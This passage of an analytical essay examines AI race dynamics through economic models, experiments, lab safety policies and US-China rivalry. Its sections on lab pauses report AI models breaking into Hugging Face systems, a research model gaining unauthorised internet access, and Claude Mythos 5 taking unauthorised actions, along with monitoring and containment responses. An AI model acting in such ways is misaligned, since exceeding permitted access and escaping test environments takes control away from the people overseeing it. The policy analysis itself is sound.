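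Racing remains an equilibrium unless the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 15 per cent here. Above that level, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

When the annual risk of disaster is below 5 per cent, the companies race, even though the danger can still be substantial. At 3 per cent a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 26 per cent. The model counts only lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would be more willing to pace if they also cared about the harm to others.

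Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because companies give up less growth by waiting for it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6 per cent. A company far above the threshold may keep racing anyway, because it would give up a lot of growth by pausing and would still be exposed to the hazard until safety caught up.

### Hidden progress

A company can race in secret while appearing to keep to a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh study this by assuming that a new model stays secret for a fixed time before the company deploys it, and that it brings in profit and creates risk only once deployed. Each company keeps to the slower pace because its rival threatens to race if it catches the company cheating. But if the delay is L years and the slower pace is a fraction g of full speed, a company that cheats can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival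 notices. If it keeps racing at full speed, the rival can never catch up.

With the numbers above, pacing can survive a delay of up to about three years if the hazard is 8 per cent, but only about one year if it is 6 per cent, because pacing is then barely better than racing and even a small secret lead is worth the risk. At 15 per cent or more, pacing can survive any delay. Below the intermediate range, no amount of openness is enough to sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, follow their internal work.

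Openness helps here, whereas in the 2013 model the danger increased when teams knew more about each other. Those teams made a single choice, so they could use the information only to judge how big a gamble they needed to take. Companies that meet repeatedly can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping its side of a bargain. Publishing a snapshot of who is ahead could therefore increase the risk, while continuously monitoring an agreed pace could reduce it.

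### The prize and the shared danger

Gan models three labs during what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to research that makes its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

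When the labs race, they spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of a catastrophe along the way. A common rule that maximised their combined payoff would cut the research share to 0.06 per cent, so progress would have to wait for the supply of computing power to grow. The takeoff would then last 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent. Under a milder rule that could delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance would still be 47 per cent.

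Racing labs delay less than they would under the common rule for two reasons. First, there is a prize for commercial leadership, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. Second, a lab that speeds up endangers its rivals' stakes as well as its own but considers only its own, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset receiving the gains a month later. The hazard externality raises this threshold to 0.75 points, and the prize raises it to 8.3.

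Gan measures the effect of each force by removing one and then the other. If he removes the prize first, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, so the prize accounts for 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33 per cent, which leaves only 39 per cent of the gap for the prize. The order matters because a lab that ignores most of the danger is also readier to take risks for the prize. He repeats the exercise for a less dangerous takeoff:

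| | More dangerous takeoff | Less dangerous takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Chance under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Prize's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Prize's share, average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The disaster probabilities and the racing speed are assumptions, and they partly determine this split. Gan takes the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the prize so that they choose that share. He therefore attributes to the prize any speed that the other forces in the model cannot explain. Real labs might race for reasons that the model leaves out, such as revenue from customers or a belief that the danger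 is small. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no strength of prize produces the assumed behaviour.

The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. Adding labs speeds up the race, shortening the takeoff from about 28 months with two labs to 18 with three and 15 with four. Making every lab raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. The chance would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing harder. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

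If labs published all their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and because all would share one frontier, the danger from a lab's research would grow in proportion to the time it gained. Actual open releases have a weaker effect because they come late and labs keep some findings to themselves. They also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

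If just one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction that all three would achieve together. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because rivals in their model slow down when a company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the other two labs speed up in response to a small cut if the prize is less than three times what each surviving lab would keep anyway.

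## Evidence that rivalry changes what AI companies do

Models of AI races assume that competitors take more risks when a rival threatens to win. Researchers have tested this assumption by having people, and later AI systems, play a simplified race. AI companies' safety policies and release decisions are a second source of evidence.

### An AI race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had each run a company racing against the other. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after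 each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

The winner also risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The researchers calculated this risk by multiplying the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Players who tied split the prize, and both faced the risk. A player who finished behind faced none.

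Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, would predict their choices. The main analysis of 338 participants supported neither prediction. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two.

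The rules may explain why raising the maximum setback risk from 60 to 90 per cent made so little difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and it creates a setback risk of only 10 per cent even in the 90 per cent group. Playing Unsafe once earns 99 points on average, while a player who never does so ties and earns 59.

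After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rivals. When a player had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more often throughout, the figure was only 1.3 and the result was borderline (p = 0.057). Some of the association may therefore reflect how a pair's whole race went rather than a reaction to the rival's last move.

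The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. The rules also give losing players a reason to play Unsafe other than catching up. A player who is sure to lose collects the higher payment each round and faces no risk of a setback, whereas a lab that is behind in a real race can still cause an accident.

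Participants could earn a bonus of at most £5, and a setback hurt nobody else. Companies decide over months, with billions of dollars at stake, and have boards, lawyers, regulators and customers to consider. A small game can show that a rival's risky move makes people more willing to take risks, but not how much testing a company would give up. Everyone in this experiment had a rival, so it could not test whether competition itself increases risk-taking. That would require a comparison group that played alone for the same prize.

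### The same race between AI models

In August 2026 a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven AI models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. People played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

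A model whose average is close to the human average may still play very differently from people. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. The model almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people hardly distinguished between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent.

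Instructions also had a much larger effect on the models than temperament had on people. The researchers' instructions described each model's executive as having one of six levels of appetite for risk. Going from the lowest to the highest raised the rate of Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to gamble had almost no relation to how they played.

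The models played against copies of themselves, so a cautious model also had a cautious rival, which may have exaggerated the differences between models. It is also unclear how well they understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven that played. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. The game results are a poor guide to what a company's managers would do, but they suggest that a company asking an AI model for strategic advice could get very different answers depending on the model and the prompt.

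### Safety policies that refer to rivals

The leading labs publish policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they require. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI announced that it might adjust the requirements in its own policy if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed. It would also have to say publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

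Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The third condition may be easier to meet than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the overall risk. The fourth requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards. Still, OpenAI promised a public announcement, so outsiders should know if it uses the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

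Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment to pause training. The original 2023 policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

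Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix lists commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
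|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All close competitors can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

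The table does not cover a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, which is the main concern in race models. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to. The first row fits the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team becomes less careful as its lead shrinks.

This is the clearest written evidence that expected competition has weakened a safety commitment, but competition was not the only reason. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to put in place alone. Firstpost reported that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, blamed "heightened competition"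 and a lack of effective regulation. The policy describes the harmful race as likely but not yet under way, so Anthropic changed its rules because of what it expected rivals to do.

A company that weakens a promise does not always become less cautious. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the company for replacing hard limits with its own judgement about whether benefits exceed risks, but he preferred that it change the policy openly rather than break its promise. If Anthropic would have ignored the old limits in a close race anyway, the new policy describes its behaviour more accurately without making the company less careful.

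### Testing, releases and spending

There is less public evidence that a company has shortened a particular test because of a particular rival. The Decoder mentions reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4, released in 2023. Competition is one possible reason. Another is that OpenAI was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and was building automated tests to keep up. An automated test can be shorter and more thorough than a manual one, so the length of a review alone does not show whether a company has become less careful.

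The best-documented response to a competitor is OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff in a note to improve ChatGPT even if that delayed other projects, including advertising and a personal assistant. It adds that he was reportedly setting aside the company's long-standing priority, building artificial general intelligence, to fend off competitors. Rivalry sped up work on one product and slowed work on others. If it also took people from long-term research, it may even have delayed more powerful AI.

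Executives have been more open about the effect of competition on investment. In a September 2025 podcast interview, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. Fear of falling behind is plainly part of this reasoning. But a company with no rivals might also build quickly if it expected demand for AI to grow, and an executive defending a large budget has reason to stress the danger of spending too little.

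### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, a model in development, without waiting for an agreement with its competitors. It had found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. Separately, OpenAI's models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

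OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company put its largest planned run on hold for longer and kept many other experiments paused until they met stricter security rules. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring the models also added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

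The delay to Astra was short. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. By 11 September, the company had launched it as GPT-6 Astra. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers the safeguards that followed. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In October, the company described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it was moving this work offline and using its strongest models to look for ways out.

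In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the decision to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's policy no longer required it to pause, and OpenAI had announced its own slowdown before Anthropic's became public. At least for a few weeks, then, two leading labs were willing to stop important work without a public promise that others would too.

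These pauses count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, but they are weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay to protect other people. A model that breaks out of its test environment threatens its developer's own systems, reputation and legal position, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to fix the problem. Models of technology races predict that companies will be too incautious mainly where the harm falls on others.

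OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra. Slowing research can free chips for customers, so a company short of chips loses less by slowing down. But this shortage came after Astra's launch, so it cannot easily explain the August pause.

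OpenAI regards competition as a reason not to slow down alone. In an essay quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. In a later post, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company described the pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground.

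### Safety as a selling point

Companies can also compete to be safer. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and hoped that its 2023 safety policy would lead others to adopt similar ones. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months, and that some companies later built filters like its own against biological weapons. Rivals may have copied the policy, but governments were also asking labs for such plans, as the UK did before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

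Under the third row of Anthropic's table, the company must try to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. This rule could spread cheap safeguards quickly. It would do less to spread expensive ones, such as the monitoring that adds a fifth to OpenAI's computing bill for the work it covers, unless customers or regulators reward their use.

A reputation for caution can attract some customers and investors and put others off. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, while another investor found the warnings credible. The objections suggest that safety talk is not simply good marketing. Because the investors disagreed about Amodei's warnings, their disagreement does not show whether the company's safeguards win or lose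 it business.

### Spending, speed and caution

People who say there is an AI race often merge three claims: that rivalry makes companies spend more, makes AI more capable sooner, and makes companies less careful. Each can be true without the others. In Tullock's model of contests, rivals spend heavily on efforts that cancel out. AI companies could likewise spend billions bidding up the price of the same chips and researchers without advancing the technology much faster. A company could also speed up by buying more chips while testing as carefully as before, or cut its testing without getting any closer to a more powerful model.

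Google DeepMind's experience shows why claims about AI companies' spending and claims about their speed of progress need separate evidence. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the lab said it had seen no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

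A steady rate of progress is evidence against a runaway race at one lab, but it does not show that competition had no effect. Without rivals, the same lab might have invested less and progressed more slowly. The lab's explanation for Argon suggests that rivalry could speed up progress indirectly, if it raises spending and that spending pays for a better model. Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu later gave more credit to AI itself, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains in an interview that The News International reported in November 2026. The two accounts may cover different periods or use different definitions, and neither separates out the effect of competition.

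The effect of rivalry on AI companies is hard to isolate because every frontier lab has competitors, so none can show how a lab would behave without them. Comparisons with an earlier period don't solve this, because chips, research methods, funding and public concern have changed along with the number of competitors. Suppose a lab spent 60 days testing its models before a strong rival appeared and 20 days afterwards. If automated tests would have cut the time to 30 days anyway, competition explains only 10 of the 40 days saved. Researchers would have to guess the 30-day figure, because the lab's records show only how long testing actually took.

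Another lab's figure cannot replace the missing one, because that lab faces the same competition and reacts to the first lab's decisions. Companies' explanations do not settle the matter either, because a company that wants to release early can blame its rivals, and one that has cut its testing under pressure has reason to attribute the cut to better tools.

Better records could still reduce the uncertainty. For each major model, a lab could log the planned release date, the planned tests and the computing power set aside for safety work, then log every change with its date and reason. An outside auditor could compare the changes made after a rival's unexpected launch with those made in quieter periods. If labs repeatedly dropped planned tests within days of such launches, but rarely at other times, that would be good evidence that competition reduces caution. The auditor would also need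 to check which tests were dropped, because removing a duplicate matters less than skipping the only test for a dangerous ability.

The same logs could help test the other two claims. Comparing budgets approved just before and after a surprise launch would show whether companies spend more in response, and later capability scores would show whether the extra spending sped up progress. These comparisons would measure the effect of a sudden increase in competition, not the effect of having competitors at all. A lab that has always had rivals may have planned around them from the start, and a log of changes would not show that.

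## Whether the United States and China are in a race

American officials often cite China as a reason not to slow AI development, much as companies cite their competitors. Their argument has four premises: a lead in AI brings lasting power, China will continue developing AI whatever the United States does, faster development widens the American lead, and safety rules slow development enough to endanger that lead. The two countries clearly compete, but their competition is a race only to the extent that being first brings lasting power. Even then, weaker safety rules would be justified only if the other three premises also held.

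### The American case for racing

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has the heading "Winning the Race" and opens with President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), in which researchers at a Washington think tank annotate the plan, reproduces the plan's argument that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and that America must win as it won the space race.

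In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect statements of the other premises from politicians in both parties. Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused for safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which assumes that China would not pause too. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wanted to beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. Trump had already rescinded President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information.

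### Would China press on regardless?

Official Chinese statements from November 2026 are more about controlling AI than winning a race. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

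Neither a plan to legislate nor a journal essay stops companies from training AI models, though, and Chinese companies are investing heavily. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this investment to argue against a proposed ban on superintelligence in October 2025. About a month before the proposal appeared, Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute concluded that a pause by America alone would give China "an enormous advantage".

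Alibaba's plans show that a Chinese company was pursuing AI while American companies did the same. They can't show what China would do if America stopped, because America hasn't stopped. Arbel and Tokson argue that believing in a race may create one. Each government sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more, as in the security dilemma, and each new round then looks like proof that the race was real all along. This plausibly explains the part of China's effort that responds to America's. But China would want AI for its factories, hospitals and army even if no American politician had ever mentioned a race, so no longer calling it a race would not end the competition.

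### Would a lead bring lasting power?

Arbel and Tokson point out that AI has no finish line like the moon landing in the space race, and that weapons developed in one country have usually spread to others able to build them. A country could make a temporary lead permanent only by using it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or force the rival to submit by threatening annihilation. They write that if this is what "winning" means, voters should be told so openly. The attempt might also fail, because many of China's nuclear weapons are not on networks that an AI could attack, and a government that expected to lose its deterrent might strike first.

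They find the economic case even weaker. Users switch between models based on price, convenience, speed and reliability as well as intelligence, so the company with the most capable model does not automatically keep the market.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades, however. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge two examples, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. They reply that those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper, whereas AI methods spread through publications, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. This is only partly convincing, because training a frontier model also takes advanced chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent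 says Chinese chips are "probably many years behind" American ones. He was defending his government's chip policy, but if he is right, America's advantage in computing power could outlast any secret about algorithms.

A lead might also compound if AI systems improve their successors. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would last, since returns to research usually diminish and the limits may ultimately be hardware and electricity, where China could have the advantage. They expect competitors to catch up soon after starting the same process. This conclusion holds only if returns diminish. If capability doubled every month in both countries and China started four months later, China would have a sixteenth of America's capability for as long as the doubling continued. If capability doubled every four months, China would have half. The same delay could therefore matter little or a great deal, depending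 on how fast AI improves itself. Evidence about that speed is still thin, and Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI speeds up its own progress.

Even a short lead could matter if a war broke out during it. Soldiers can fight only with the equipment they have, so a military lead depends on how quickly an army adopts new models as well as on who trains them first. Suppose American models are four months ahead, but the US military takes 18 months to put a model into service and China's takes 12. China would then field each level of capability two months before the United States. A government worried about a short war might gain more by speeding up procurement than by speeding up research.

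### Does going faster widen the lead?

AI knowledge has often spread from leaders to followers. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. The Chinese lab DeepSeek built some of its models on Llama, which Meta had released openly, and Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's methods in turn. OpenAI withheld its methods when it launched o1 in September 2024, but the launch itself revealed the main secret, that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before it answered. DeepSeek released a model of the same kind, R1, four months later.

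Distillation is a more direct route. A lab sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, to imitate abilities that cost the other lab far more to develop. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has documented campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why blocking a few heavy users would not stop the campaigns. Arbel and Tokson also mention that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence of distillation, because the web is full of ChatGPT's answers and V3 could have learned to do this from them. Neither fact shows how much of the Chinese labs' progress came from distillation rather than their own research.

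In December 2026 the strongest public models are American, while the best models with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are Chinese and some months behind. Comparisons of public models may understate the gap, since American labs have stronger models they have not released, which outsiders cannot distil.

If followers learn mainly from the leader's releases, going faster increases the leader's advantage in capability but not its head start in time. Suppose Chinese labs always need four months to reproduce what American labs release. If American progress becomes twice as fast, the capability gap roughly doubles, but China still reaches each level four months later. Both countries then have half as long to make each level safe. To lengthen the delay, America would have to make its models harder to copy or steal, or make it harder for China to train its own.

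A lab that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue that would pay for the next one. Spies could also steal the secret model. Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies' networked data centres easier targets for spies than classified nuclear facilities, especially when companies are in a hurry.

### How much speed do safety rules cost?

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the rule. A requirement to report test results takes some staff time, whereas a ban on training larger models stops progress. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. The pause did not halt all of the company's progress, but if it had, it would have used up about an eighth of a four-month lead. A rule that requires better protection against theft could even lengthen the lead.

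Many small delays can still add up, and politicians who object to a separate AI law in each state have a reasonable point about cost. That is a reason to compare the delay each rule causes with the harm it prevents. Arbel and Tokson want AI regulated as other industries are, by weighing costs against benefits, and complain that people who talk of a race treat deregulation as a necessity rather than one option. They want America to compete on safety and reliability as well as capability.

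### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues test the claim that a state always does better by racing. In their model, two states either race towards artificial superintelligence, which would greatly exceed people in nearly all economically relevant work, or pause to make it safe. If both choose the same strategy, the state in front wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

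where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With no lead, P is 50 per cent. A lead of 0.1 raises it to 73 per cent if σ is 0.1, but only to 62 per cent if σ is 0.2.

Racing against a rival that pauses benefits a state as much as a 0.15 increase in its lead, but it also brings a 15 per cent chance that the state's superintelligence escapes control. Roussel and colleagues base this risk figure on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states lose C.

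Take two equal states with σ = 0.1, a winner that takes everything (W = 1), and a catastrophe four times as bad as winning is good (C = 4). If A races while B pauses, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 82 per cent. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4), which is 0.20. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, worth 0.50. The full set of payoffs is:

| | B pauses | B races |
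|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A −0.31, B 0.20 |
| **A races** | A 0.20, B −0.31 | A −0.18, B −0.18 |

Each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. This is the Stag Hunt again, so a moratorium would require the states to trust each other, but neither would have to sacrifice its own interests. With the other numbers unchanged, the outcome depends on C. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they may both race or both pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If losing were less bad, with W at 0.7, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

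A large lead changes the result. With a lead of 0.3, the front-runner would win 95 per cent of the time if both states raced, and still 82 per cent of the time if it paused while its rival raced, so it does better to pause even if the rival never does. The trailing state, which has little chance of winning safely, keeps racing unless C is above 3.9. On these numbers, the further ahead America is, the less reason it has to cut back on safety out of fear of China.

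The model understates what the states would lose by pausing, because it assumes that one of them still wins the full prize afterward. A real moratorium would delay the benefits for both. Even if the delay halved the prize in the example, pausing together would still be worth 0.25 to each state, more than the 0.20 from breaking away. A harder problem is that each state chooses only once and the model includes no inspections. A government that could not check whether its rival had paused might race even in the middle range.

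Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, but argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious cost. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Part of their evidence is Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump rescinded. The Qiushi essay, published six months after their paper, is better evidence for their argument.

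### When fear of the rival decides

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a much bleaker answer for a race that is already under way. A state that deploys advanced AI first pays a development cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and the state wins a prize V; otherwise both states suffer a loss of D. In the winner-takes-all version, the state that waits gets nothing if the AI is safe and loses D if it isn't. Deploying is therefore better than waiting when

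πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D.

The loss from a disaster appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, which leaves πV > I, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision.

Suppose development costs $1 trillion, the prize is worth $5 trillion, a disaster would cost each state $50 trillion, and the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Deploying first has an expected value of −$7 trillion, while waiting has an expected value of −$10 trillion, so each state would rather deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. If the disaster were twice as costly, the figures would be −$17 trillion and −$20 trillion, and deploying would still be better by $3 trillion.

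A state has more reason to go first if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it believes the rival's AI has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, waiting is worth −$15 trillion and the advantage of going first grows from $3 trillion to $8 trillion. Doubling the cost of a disaster then raises the advantage to $13 trillion, so the more a state fears disaster, the more reason it has to hurry. Washington and Beijing could each believe that the other's AI is less safe.

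The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power that refrains from striking first normally survives, so the horror of war is a reason to wait. In the AI model, a state that waits gains no safety, because its rival deploys anyway. The result assumes the second premise of the case for racing instead of supporting it. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both would get zero, and the severity of a disaster would matter again. In Roussel's model, states can pause together, which accounts for most of the difference between the two models. What a government should do depends less on how bad a catastrophe would be than on whether its restraint would change the other government's behavior.

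The preemption model also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race, since the prize for winning stays the same. In the summer of 2026, American labs paused some training after incidents far short of a disaster. This is only mild evidence against the prediction, because the pauses lasted weeks and were largely to fix the labs' own security.

### How Washington slows American companies

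The United States regularly holds back its own companies, which a government would not do if it believed every delay helped China. Chip export controls are the longest-running example. They are meant to slow Chinese labs, although they cost American chipmakers sales, and they can extend an American lead even if AI methods leak.

The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip export controls during 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips sold to China with case-by-case review. Under the rule, a company can ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers, and production for China must not divert factory capacity from chips for the United States. In guidance dated 31 May, the department's Bureau of Industry and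 Security reminded exporters that the licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

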